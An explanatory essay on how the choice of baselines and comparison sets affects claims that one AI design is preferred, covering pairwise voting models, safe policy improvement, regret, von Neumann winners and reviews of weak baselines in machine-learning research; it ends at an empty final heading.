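# Choosing Baselines When Claiming That One AI Design Is Preferred to Others

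## What "preferred" means when designs are compared

People who build, buy or study AI systems often claim that one design is better than others. A laboratory may report that a new training method produces a better model than the usual method, or a company may tell customers that its chatbot gives better answers than a competitor's. Whether such a claim is true depends on the alternatives, because the same design can do better than one alternative and worse than another on the same test. Anyone making or judging such a claim therefore needs to know which alternatives it covers.

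A "design" can be a whole system, a method for training one, or a policy, which is a rule that says what a system does in each situation. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a policy more narrowly, for agents that learn from rewards, as a probabilistic mapping from states to actions. "Probabilistic" means that a policy can involve chance: a system might answer a doubtful question seven times in ten and pass it to a human the other three. (What a government decides about housing or pensions is a different thing, a public policy.)

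Calling a design preferred, unlike calling it good, requires something to compare it with. The comparison set is all the alternatives that someone actually compared the design with. A rival is any alternative that is in that set or could have been, because an untested alternative can still be the better choice. Philosophers similarly tie preference to a set. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a preference is always for one item over another, and the formal relation ranges over a specified set of alternatives.

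In machine learning, a baseline is a model used as a reference point for comparison. Google gives the example of logistic regression, a simple statistical method, as a baseline for a deep neural network, and adds that a baseline helps developers quantify the minimum performance a new model needs to be useful. Knowing that a new model meets this minimum is informative, but a reader who mistakes the baseline for the best available alternative will overrate the new model.

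Clinical trials have a control arm, a group that gets an alternative instead of the treatment under test. The FDA's guidance *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) explains that this group lets researchers separate the effects of the treatment from those of the disease's natural course, people's expectations or other treatment. The control arm shows what would have happened to the patients without the treatment, or with a different one already known to work. Control arms are harder to set up than AI baselines. Two programs can answer the same thousand test questions, but a patient can't both take a drug and not take it, so researchers need a second group of similar patients, and they usually form the groups at random.

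### Two meanings of "preferred"

People call a design "preferred" when it scores higher than a rival on some measure, such as the share of test questions it gets right, or when judges shown both designs' outputs choose its output. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, sorts the everyday uses of the word into four concepts, two of which apply here. In a comparative evaluation, someone judges x to be better than y in some respect. In a choice ranking, someone who knows that x and y are both available picks x. A test score supports a comparative evaluation that Hausman would call partial, because it ranks the designs by one criterion. A total evaluation covers everything the person considers relevant, and the partial evaluations that go into it often conflict.

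The best-known source of choices between AI systems is Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes how it works. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes that one is better, that they tie or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The votes feed a public leaderboard. Developers also use such comparisons to train models.

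The "both are bad" button matters because, without it, a win could go to the better of two useless answers, and the record would look the same as a win between two excellent ones. Chen and colleagues model a vote with three quantities: the quality that the voter sees in each answer, q_a and q_b, and a threshold r that an answer must reach to be acceptable. If both q_a and q_b are below r, the voter rejects both answers. Otherwise the voter prefers the one with the higher quality.

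### An invented example: the benefit-enquiry line

Suppose that a public agency wants an AI system to answer enquiries about benefits. The agency and all its figures are invented. A developer offers a new design that resolves 74% of enquiries correctly. An older model with its default prompt, the standing instructions that come with it, resolves 61%. The same older model with a prompt that someone has written carefully for this job resolves 75%. Trained staff resolve 80%, at four times the cost per enquiry. To keep the sums simple, the three AI options cost the same as each other and the percentages are exact. (In a real test on 1,000 enquiries, chance alone could easily produce a gap of one point.)

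| Rival | Share of all enquiries the rival resolves | Result for the new design (74%) |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, default prompt | 61% | wins by 13 points |
| Older model, careful prompt | 75% | loses by 1 point |
| Trained staff, answering every enquiry | 80% | loses by 6 points |
| Trained staff, at equal spending | 20% | wins by 54 points |

The developer could truthfully advertise a gain of 13 points, or say that the new design cuts failures by a third, from 39% to 26%, which sounds better. Both claims depend on the default prompt. With some work on its instructions, the older model outperforms the new design, so an agency that already owns the older model would do better to rewrite the prompt than to buy the new design.

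Each rival in the table is a useful comparison for some decision. The 13-point difference is useful to an agency that runs the older model unmodified and has nobody to improve the prompt. An agency deciding whether to buy a new model needs the careful prompt in the comparison. If an agency is deciding whether to replace staff with software, the comparison has to include the staff.

The staff appear twice, once with cost left out of the comparison and once with it included. When staff answer every enquiry, they resolve 80%, the highest rate of any option. But they cost four times as much as the AI system, so a budget that lets the AI system answer everyone lets staff answer only one caller in four. Staff still resolve 80% of the enquiries they answer, but the other callers get no answer, so they resolve only 20% of all enquiries, the lowest rate of any option.

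Whether staff or the new design resolves more enquiries depends on the budget. Let b be the agency's budget divided by what the AI system costs for all enquiries. Staff can answer b/4 of the callers and resolve 0.80 × b/4 = 0.20b of all enquiries, until b reaches 4 and they can answer everyone. The new design resolves 0.74 of all enquiries, which staff match when 0.20b = 0.74, or b = 3.7. The new design resolves more below that budget, and staff resolve more above it.

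Even this calculation treats a caller who gets no answer the same as a caller who gets a wrong one. If a wrong answer costs someone a month's rent while an unanswered caller just tries again, the staff look much better at equal spending. They fail at most 5% of all callers after taking the enquiry (a fifth of a quarter), while the new design fails 26%. The table doesn't show how bad a wrong answer is, so the agency has to decide that before it has what Hausman calls a total evaluation.

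Judges could rank the designs differently again. Say the agency shows claimants pairs of answers and asks which they would rather have received, and 60% choose the new design over the older model with the careful prompt, even though the new design resolves fewer enquiries. Claimants may like its tone or find it clearer, and most of them can't check whether it applied the right income limit. The "preferred" design is then the older model with the careful prompt if the word means scoring higher on the measure, but the new design if it means being chosen by the judges. A report that doesn't specify the meaning could support either purchase.

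### When another option changes the choice

A judge's choice between two answers might depend on what else is on the screen. Scores on a fixed test do not have this problem. The older model resolves 75% of the enquiries no matter how many other systems take the test.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is the condition that this does not happen. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, state it for two options i and j that belong to a set C and also to a larger set C′ that contains C:

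P(i | C) / P(j | C) = P(i | C′) / P(j | C′)

Here P(i | C) is the probability that the judge picks i from the set of options C. In words, the odds of choosing i over j stay the same when someone adds or removes other options.

Regularity is a weaker condition: adding an option cannot raise another option's share. As a formula, for any i in the original set,

P(i | C′) ≤ P(i | C)

When claimants choose between only the new design and the careful prompt, 60% choose the new design and 40% choose the careful prompt, which gives the new design odds of 1.5. The agency then adds the older model's default-prompt answer as a third option. The table gives three invented outcomes to show how the conditions differ.

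| Options on offer | New design | Careful prompt | Default prompt | Odds, new to careful | IIA | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 60% | 40% | not offered | 1.5 | | |
| Three, outcome 1 | 50% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 1.5 | holds | holds |
| Three, outcome 2 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 1.0 | broken | holds |
| Three, outcome 3 | 65% | 25% | 10% | 2.6 | broken | broken |

In outcome 1, the default prompt takes voters from the other two designs in proportion to their shares. In outcome 2, it takes them all from the new design, which changes the odds between those two designs but raises neither one's share. Outcome 3 is strange because the new design gains five points when a competitor that few people want is added.

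Rath and colleagues note that any breach of regularity is also a breach of IIA, while IIA can fail when regularity holds. If a new option takes a share d and the odds among the old options stay fixed, every old option must keep the same fraction, 1 − d, of its previous share. An old option's share can therefore rise only if those odds change.

People and language models both violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which complicates claims of preference. If IIA held, the odds between two designs would be the same in every comparison set, and nobody could improve a design's standing against a rival by adding a third option. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) points out that, in the simplest case, someone who chooses A from {A, B} but B from {A, B, C} is not following any single ordering of the options.

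That need not be a mistake by the judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a polite dinner guest who takes nothing when the only other option is the last apple in the basket. If there is also an orange, she takes the apple, because she no longer deprives anyone of the last piece of fruit. Her behaviour is reasonable, even though it violates regularity by raising her chance of taking the apple from 0 to 1 when the orange is added. The set of options can also carry information. For example, a third answer that gives the current income limit may show a claimant that one of the first two used last year's limit.

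IIA is also narrower than its name might suggest. It concerns only whether the other options on offer change a judge's preference between two designs. Even if claimants satisfied it perfectly, the new design could win every vote in its comparison set and still lose to a rival that the agency never showed them.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Judges usually vote on pairs, while readers want a single ranked list. The usual bridge between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option one score and derives every head-to-head win rate from the difference in scores:

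logit P(i beats j) = s_i − s_j

The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, also give an equivalent form that is easier to work with by hand. Each option i has a positive strength π_i, the exponential of its score, and

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

If the new design has a strength of 3, the careful prompt 2 and the default prompt 1, the new design beats the careful prompt in 3/5 of votes, the 60% from before, and the default prompt in 3/4. The corresponding scores are about 1.10, 0.69 and 0. The model also gives a win rate of 2/3 for the careful prompt against the default prompt, even if nobody compared those two directly. This is a large part of its appeal, because a site with a hundred AI models has 4,950 possible pairs, and some of them will have few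 votes or none.

The model is linked to IIA by Luce's Choice Axiom, which the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959. Under the axiom, the probability of choosing an option from a subset is the option's share in the full set divided by the subset's total share. Outcome 1 above fits the axiom. Strengths of 3, 2 and 1 give shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and if the agency withdraws the default prompt, the new design gets (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 60%. Hamilton and colleagues show that applying the axiom to a set of two gives the Bradley–Terry formula.

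Giving each option a single score also limits which results the model can fit. Odds must multiply along a chain of comparisons, so if the new design beats the careful prompt at 1.5 to 1, and the careful prompt beats the default prompt at 2 to 1, the new design must beat the default prompt at 3 to 1. No set of scores can fit majority preferences that run in a circle, with each option beating the next and the last beating the first. The basic model doesn't allow ties either, although *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) describes extensions that do.

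The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised the Bradley–Terry model for chess in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Hamilton and colleagues list later uses, including college sports, journal citations, wine tasting, educational assessment and the development of language models. Researchers also use it to rank machine-learning algorithms across many data sets. Arena has released the code behind all its leaderboards. That code can fit the model to visitors' votes in a few lines.

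Leaderboards often report scores on the Elo scale used in chess. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains that a gap of 400 points on this scale means odds of about 10 to 1. The new design's 60% win rate over the careful prompt is a lead of about 70 points. Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, because adding 1,000 points to every score doesn't change any predicted win rate. A rating of 1,300 is therefore neither high nor low except in comparison with the other models on the list.

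## Beating one rival, every listed rival or every feasible rival

The developer in the benefits example could claim that the new design beats the older model with its default prompt, that it is the best system on a list, or that no feasible system would do better. These claims need different evidence, and adding a rival to the comparison set affects them differently.

| Claim | What a buyer can conclude from it | Effect of adding a rival |
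|---|---|---|
| Beats one named rival | Replacing that rival with this design is an improvement | None |
| Best of those listed | Nothing else on the list is a better choice | Can make the claim false |
| Best of all feasible designs | Looking for other designs is pointless | None if the claim is true, but one better rival refutes it |

The new design beats the default prompt by 13 points no matter how many other systems the agency tests, so that claim is durable but narrow. The claim that the new design is "best of those listed" is true if the list's only other system is the default prompt, but becomes false when someone adds the careful prompt, which scores 75%. As long as the head-to-head results stay fixed, adding systems to the list can make a design lose the title but never regain it, so a developer who wants the title has a reason to keep the list short. Each claim also needs its own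 statistical test.

To claim that a design is the best of all feasible designs, the developer needs an argument that covers untested systems. A ceiling on the measure can provide one. Suppose that 10% of callers leave out a fact needed to resolve their enquiry. No system can then resolve more than 90% of enquiries, so the new design, at 74%, is at most 16 points behind the best feasible one. That is a weak conclusion, but it would be a strong one if the design resolved 89%, because the gap could then be at most 1 point. Votes have no such ceiling, so the developer can't use them to put a limit on how badly a design might lose to an untested rival.

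### A guarantee against one baseline policy

Sometimes a developer can prove a claim about a single rival before anyone uses the new design. Suppose that an organisation has a policy in use, has kept records of its decisions and their results, and can't safely experiment on real people to find a better one. In safe policy improvement, an algorithm learns a new policy π from those records, with a guarantee relative to the old one, the baseline policy π_b:

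P( V(π) ≥ V(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

V is a policy's value, the average total reward it earns, usually with later rewards counting for less. In words, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value is no more than ζ below the baseline's. With the default prompt as the baseline, ζ at 2 percentage points and δ at 0.05, the agency can be 95% confident that the new policy resolves at least 59% of enquiries. Because ζ allows a shortfall, the new policy need not improve on the baseline, as Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen note in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

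The difficulty is that the records may contain few examples of some actions. If the old policy took an action only three times and all three callers did well, the action will appear always to work. An algorithm that picks the policy with the best estimated results will favour flukes of this kind. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents an algorithm that avoids this by counting how often each action appears in each situation. If the count is below a threshold, N∧, the new policy keeps the old (baseline) policy's probability for that action. The rest of the probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

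Suppose there are 200 records of an uncommon enquiry, such as one about housing costs for a part-time student. The old policy answered 100 of these callers directly, passed 60 to staff and asked 40 for more detail. With a threshold of 50 records, there are too few cases of asking for detail, so the new policy keeps asking for it 20% of the time. If passing the call to staff has a higher estimated value than answering directly, the new policy does so in the other 80% of calls.

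A higher threshold gives a stronger guarantee but leaves less room for improvement, and a useful guarantee can require an enormous amount of data. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) calculates how much is needed for a toy problem in which a boat drifts on a river of 25 squares. The boat has five possible moves and earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall without going over. The baseline policy scores 29.5 and the best possible policy scores 43.1. To guarantee, with 95% confidence, a score at most 8 points below the baseline, the algorithm needs about 1.8 million records of a move in a given square before it may change how often the boat makes that move there. Even then, the guaranteed score of 21.5 is barely better than the 20.7 that random moves score.

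When the same researchers ignored the guarantee and chose the threshold for performance alone, they set it at 7. In the worst 1% of runs, the method still did far better than ordinary learning from the same records. Copying the baseline policy is therefore a sensible precaution in practice, although the proof is only informative at thresholds that few organisations could meet. Scholl and colleagues also found that a published safety proof for a softer version of the method depended on an assumption that doesn't hold in general. Two later works had already repeated that proof's conclusion.

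The baseline policy can also be a rule that a group of people follows but nobody has written down. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) estimate it from how often those people took each action in each situation. The guarantee still holds with larger δ and ζ, and the increase in ζ shrinks as the number of recorded cases grows.

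The baseline policy may still be poor. A new policy that resolves 59% of enquiries satisfies the agency's guarantee even though the careful prompt resolves 75%. If the baseline policy gives dangerous advice in rare cases, the new policy copies that advice, because the records contain few such cases. Galesloot and colleagues therefore add a standard that doesn't depend on the baseline policy. Their "shield" uses the records to rule out actions that are too likely to lead to a state someone has marked as unsafe.

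### Regret against a class of policies

With enough records of every action in every situation, the guarantee extends beyond the baseline policy. Laroche and colleagues point out that the policy with the best estimated value is then, with high probability, within ζ of the best possible policy. This comparison includes policies that nobody has run, but only those that choose among the recorded actions in the recorded situations. For example, if the old system never phoned anyone back, the comparison excludes every policy that does.

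Regret is the usual measure of how far a policy falls short of the best in a class. For a class Π and a fixed measure of value,

regret(π, Π) = max over π′ in Π of V(π′) − V(π)

If the class contains only the new design and the default prompt, the new design's regret is zero. It rises to 1 point when the careful prompt is added, and to 6 points when the agency also includes trained staff answering every enquiry. Adding a policy can never reduce regret, because the maximum is still taken over all the earlier policies.

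*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) defines regret for a system that picks two answers in each round and learns which one the user prefers. Regret is the total margin by which the best single policy in the class, chosen with hindsight, would have beaten the answers the system picked. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average margin per round shrinks towards zero. This result holds for every policy in the class at once, even if there are too many to test one by one.

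The choice of reference can also change which policy looks best. When every policy's value is known, changing the reference adds the same constant to every policy's loss, so the order stays the same. The order can change when some values are uncertain and the decision-maker prepares for the worst case. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2023) studies when doctors should use right heart catheterization, an invasive diagnostic procedure. It lets a death that the procedure causes count for more than a death that the procedure could have prevented. Nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared both with and without the procedure, so the data give only a range for each policy's value. The paper looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss relative to each of three references, which are always using the procedure, never using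 it and using it optimally, and the resulting rules differ substantially.

A design that has lost first place can even regain it when designs are compared by regret. Under the minimax regret rule, a planner lists several scenarios, works out each option's regret in each scenario, and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose the agency doesn't know whether the benefit rules will change next year. The table shows invented percentages of enquiries resolved.

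| Option | Rules stay | Rules change | Largest regret, first two options | Largest regret, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New design | 74% | 60% | 1 | 16 |
| Careful prompt | 75% | 57% | 3 | 15 |
| Specialised system | 90% | 30% | not offered | 30 |

Adding the specialised system changes the rule's choice from the new design to the careful prompt, even though the specialised system is the worst of the three by this rule and the other two haven't changed. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) calls it well known that minimax regret violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, prove that any option that is strictly the cheapest in at least one scenario can become the minimax regret choice if someone adds a suitable option. They warn that a firm bidding for a project could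 exploit this. Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret to decide which network projects to start.

Assigning probabilities to the scenarios removes the effect. If the agency thinks both scenarios are equally likely, the new design averages 67%, the careful prompt 66% and the specialised system 60%, so the new design ranks above the careful prompt whether or not the specialised system is included. Anderson and Zachary show that this is essentially the only way to remove the effect, because any rule that minimises a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets and satisfies IIA is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. Someone then has to defend the probabilities used.

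### When preferences run in a circle

Votes create a further problem, because there may be no best option even when everyone knows every result. When judges compare designs in pairs, the natural meaning of "best of those listed" is a Condorcet winner, a policy that wins more than half of the votes against each other policy in the set.

Claimants choose the new design, A, over the careful prompt, B, 60% of the time, so A is the Condorcet winner when these are the only two options. The agency then adds a third system, C. Claimants choose B over C 60% of the time and C over A 60% of the time. A still beats B, but every design now loses to another, so the set has no Condorcet winner.

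This can happen even when every individual's ranking is consistent. If a third of claimants rank the designs A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A and the rest rank them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of votes on each pair would miss this cycle, because it would give all three designs the same score and predict an even split on every pair.

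A Condorcet winner tends to become less likely as the number of options grows. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) cite a simulation with 15 voters and a standard political-science model of preferences. The share of cases with a Condorcet winner fell from 98% with three options to 59% with 50. They also cite a review of 37 empirical studies, which concluded that preference cycles, which can prevent any option from beating all the others, are possible but probably not widespread. Dudík and colleagues took random subsets of 136 ways of ranking search results, simulated users' clicks, and found that Condorcet winners became rarer very quickly as the subsets grew. A developer with three candidate designs can reasonably expect one to beat the others, but that expectation is much less safe with hundreds of candidates.

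*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for circles among language models, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, with another language model as the judge. When GPT-4-Turbo compared three models' answers, its preferences were inconsistent on 4% to 8% of the test instructions, most often when the three models were about equally strong. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23%. Averaged over all the instructions, however, no three of the 20 models formed a circle. Some rankings still changed with the choice of baseline model, because the win margins were inconsistent even where the order of the models was not. For whole systems, then, a circle may be less of a concern than a ranking that depends on one baseline.

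### The von Neumann winner

Even when every single policy loses to some other, a random mixture of policies can be unbeaten. For the earlier circle of A, B and C, the table shows how often judges prefer the option in each row. A design's match against itself counts as a tie.

| Option | Against A | Against B | Against C | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
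| C | 60% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Equal mixture of A, B and C | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The equal mixture uses each design for a third of enquiries, at random. Against A, it wins (50% + 40% + 60%) / 3 = 50% of votes, and it also wins 50% against B and against C. Every other mixture loses to at least one design. If a, b and c are the probabilities of using A, B and C, a mixture avoids losing to A only if c is at least b, to B only if a is at least c, and to C only if b is at least a. All three conditions hold only when the probabilities are equal.

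Dudík and colleagues named such a policy a von Neumann winner. Others call it a minimax winner or, in voting theory, a maximal lottery. It is the policy, possibly a mixture, that solves

max over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

For each policy π, the inner part finds the rival π′ against which π does worst. The outer part then picks the policy whose worst result is best. Unlike a Condorcet winner, a von Neumann winner always exists. The argument uses a game in which two players each choose a policy or a mixture of policies, and the judges decide who wins. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the highest win rate the first player can guarantee equals the lowest win rate the second player can hold them to. Both players have the same options, so neither has an advantage and that rate must be 50%.

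When a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only von Neumann winner, so the rule produces a mixture only when no single policy beats all the others. The mixtures also tend to be small. In more than a million sets of search rankers that Dudík and colleagues sampled, no von Neumann winner contained more than five rankers, and the vast majority contained one or three.

This makes the von Neumann winner a useful goal when judges' preferences don't fit a single score. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) points out that a reward function, which assigns each behaviour a number, also can't represent preferences that run in a circle. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023), the goal is a policy close to the highest reward if a reward function explains the votes, and the von Neumann winner if none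 does. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also uses a modified form of the von Neumann winner as a training target.

The claim that no policy beats the von Neumann winner covers only the class of policies that someone chose to search, because both the maximum and the minimum range over that class. Suppose a new design D beats A, B and C 70% of the time each. The equal mixture of A, B and C then loses to D 70% of the time, and D alone is the new von Neumann winner. Searching the old class more thoroughly would not have revealed this weakness, because D wasn't in it. For instance, a class of all prompts for one model excludes every design that uses a different model. Even within the class, it can be hard to find the rival that does best against the mixture.

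The guarantee also holds only on average over enquiries, so a von Neumann winner can tie or win overall while losing badly on enquiries about disability benefits, if those are a small share of the total. An agency that particularly cares about those callers would have to compare the designs separately on their enquiries.

### Objections to recommending a lottery

A lottery would be awkward for an agency to adopt. Two claimants with identical questions could get answers from different systems purely by chance, and the one who got the worse answer could fairly complain. The agency would also have to pay for, maintain and check three systems instead of one. Swamy and colleagues show that a mixture can be turned into a single randomised policy, so a developer needn't store the policies separately, but chance would still determine which answer a claimant gets. The lottery also only ties with each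 of the three designs, and a tie doesn't mean that its answers are good.

Brandl and colleagues accept that a lottery would be highly controversial in an election such as the US presidential election. They think it more suitable for small choices that people make often, such as where colleagues have lunch, because luck evens out over many draws. An enquiry line has features of both cases. Luck would even out for the agency over thousands of calls, but not for someone who calls once about a month's rent.

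Their main defence is that ties have to be broken somehow. If exactly half of the voters prefer each of two options, picking either one outright is unfair to the half who prefer the other, and they regard a circle as the same kind of tie among three or more options. They also note that the probabilities can stand for shares of time or money, so an agency could divide its budget among three suppliers without drawing lots. Brandl and colleagues prove that, among methods meeting some basic requirements, only maximal lotteries satisfy two consistency conditions. The first is that if two groups of voters would each accept a lottery, the combined group must accept it as well. The second is that adding variants of one option must not change the chances of the others. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites this result in applying voting methods to evaluate AI agents.

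Before drawing lots, though, the agency should ask why the preferences form a cycle. With the three equal groups of claimants, giving each group its favourite design would do much better than a lottery. Against A, this policy would tie among the third of claimants whose favourite is A and win among everyone else, for a win rate of 1/6 + 2/3, or about 83%. This works only if the agency can tell which group a caller belongs to, perhaps by asking whether they want a short answer or a detailed one.

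If it can't, choosing a single design may still be reasonable. In the 60% circle, any one of the three wins at least 40% of votes against each of the others, only ten points less than the mixture. A modest difference in price, or in how many enquiries the designs resolve, could easily matter more than that.

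## Choosing baselines for a machine-learning comparison

The right baselines for a new design depend on the decision that a reader will make with the result, as the benefits example showed. For an agency deciding whether to buy the design, the first baseline should be whatever the agency would use if the design did not exist, which may not be the system it runs today. Without the new design, an agency that now runs the older model with the default prompt might pay someone to write the careful prompt, or hire more staff.

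The developer then adds the best known method for the same job, a simple method, a trivial predictor and at least one ablation. A trivial predictor ignores most or all of its input, for example by giving everyone the same answer. An ablation is the new design with one part removed. In this example, the new design combines a new model with a look-up module, which finds the current benefit rules before the model answers. The agency has nobody to improve its prompt. The table adds three invented figures to the earlier ones.

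| Baseline | What a comparison with it shows | Version for the enquiry line | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agency would otherwise use | What buying the design would change | Older model, default prompt | 61% |
| Best known method | Whether the design is an advance | Older model, careful prompt | 75% |
| Simple method | Whether the extra complexity gains anything | Keyword search of the agency's website | 52% |
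| Trivial predictor | Whether a good score takes any skill | The same leaflet for every caller | 30% |
| Ablation | How much one part contributes | New design without the look-up module | 73% |

The new design resolves 74%, so it does much more than a leaflet or a search box. In the ablation, the look-up module adds only 1 of the 13 points by which the new design beats the default prompt, which is awkward for a developer who advertises the module. The other 12 points could come from the new model or from the developer's better prompt for it. Running the new model with the default prompt would help separate the two.

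A trivial predictor matters most as a baseline when one answer is usually right. If 98% of the messages a safety monitor reads are harmless, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 98% of the time, so 97% accuracy is no evidence that a monitor works.

Before seeing the scores, the developer should write down why they chose each baseline and why they left out any obvious rival. *MRFlow* (2026), a paper on predicting how cells respond to interventions, has a table that lists each baseline's role and the source of its code. All the methods in the table share the same test conditions and scoring script.

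### Speed claims for fluid equations

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) measures how common weak baselines are in a field where researchers train neural networks to try to solve the equations that describe fluids faster than standard numerical solvers do. A standard solver can trade accuracy for speed, for instance by using a coarser grid. The review therefore requires a fair test to compare the two solvers at equal accuracy or equal running time. It also requires the standard solver to be an efficient one for the equation in question.

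McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles that compared a learned solver's speed with a standard solver's. In 76 of them the authors claimed that the learned solver was better, and 60 of those 76 (79%) broke at least one rule for a fair comparison. Other writers sometimes retell this figure loosely. For example, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) write in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that the 60 papers underreported the baselines of the numerical methods. McGreivy and Hakim counted unfair comparisons, and some of the learned solvers might have won fair ones. Of the 60 articles, 25 used an inefficient standard solver. The other 35 broke only the rule on equal accuracy, commonly by timing the learned solver against the slow, very precise solver that produced its training data. McGreivy and Hakim point out that this method could make a standard solver run at low accuracy look orders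 of magnitude faster than the same solver run at high accuracy.

McGreivy and Hakim also reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and in seven of them the standard solver beat the learned one. In the most cited article, the learned solver's speedup fell from as much as 1,000 times to 7 times, which may still be useful. The ten comparisons came mostly from well-known papers on simple problems, so they don't show that 70% of the field's results would reverse.

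Some authors leave out the speed comparison. The review sampled 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, a type of learned solver that specialists know to be slower than standard solvers at this task. All 60 used a standard solver to check accuracy, so the authors had probably noticed how fast it was, but only 7 reported the relative speed anywhere. Of the 76 articles that claimed a win, however, 61 reported it in the abstract.

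Even a fair test of speed ignores what it costs to build the learned solver. McGreivy and Hakim suggest reporting the number of runs, N, after which it has paid for itself. If producing the training data takes time C_data, training takes C_train, the standard solver takes t_B per run, and the learned solver is s times faster, then

N = (C_data + C_train) / (t_B × (1 − 1/s))

If a learned solver takes 100 hours to prepare and runs ten times as fast as a standard solver that takes one minute per run, it breaks even after about 6,700 runs. An engineer who needs 500 runs should use the standard solver.

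In *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (2009), Armstrong, Moffat, Webber and Zobel reviewed about a decade of search-engine papers that used standard document collections. The papers kept reporting significant improvements, but scores showed no upward trend because the baselines were often weaker than systems that were already years old. If every paper starts from a score of 0.20 and reaches 0.25, but an old system scored 0.28, the field can publish gains for ten years without making progress. Jimmy Lin argued in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (2018) that papers on neural networks for search were repeating the mistake.

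### Simple baselines in single-cell biology

Biologists want to predict how a cell's gene activity changes after a perturbation, such as switching a gene on or off. Several groups have built foundation models, large neural networks trained on data from millions of cells, and some said their models could make these predictions. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five foundation models and two other deep-learning models against deliberately simple baselines in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*.

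One experiment used data on 100 genes activated singly and 124 pairs of genes activated together. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and then had to predict the other 62 pairs. The researchers repeated this with five random splits. Their "additive" baseline uses no data on pairs at all:

prediction for A and B together = y_A + y_B − y_0

Here y_A and y_B are the average log-scale gene activity after activating each gene alone, and y_0 is the activity in untreated cells. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this sum.

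The additive baseline can't identify interactions, which are gene pairs whose joint effect differs from the sum of their individual effects. These pairs are often the interesting ones, but no model identified them better than a baseline that always predicts no change. When the task was to predict the effect of perturbing a gene absent from the training perturbations, none of the models tested consistently beat a simple linear model or even the average of the training data.

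The papers that introduced these models included baselines, but Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues think some of them may have been too easy to beat. The linear model in one paper appears to have predicted no change for any unseen gene. CPA, another common baseline, was not designed for unseen genes. To avoid putting the new models at a disadvantage, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' creators to check their code. The main limitation of their study is that it used only four data sets, all from cancer cell lines.

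A larger benchmark, *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026), gives a more mixed result. It tested 13 methods on 25 data sets with 24 measures, and performance depended strongly on the measure. The correlation between predicted and observed gene activity was above 0.95 for most data sets, but it was highest when the perturbation had barely changed the cell, where a prediction of no change would also do well. In two of the three tasks, a method called PerturbNet was the best at identifying which genes had changed. No method transferred consistently to new cell types. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that the question is not yet settled.

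Beating a trivial predictor is informative when the reader knows what that rules out. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) uses a baseline that predicts the same average perturbed cell every time, and explains that a model must learn something specific to each perturbation to beat it. This is a low bar, but *Systema* found that three established methods did only about as well as simple averages on ten data sets.

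### Choosing weak rivals and handicapping strong ones

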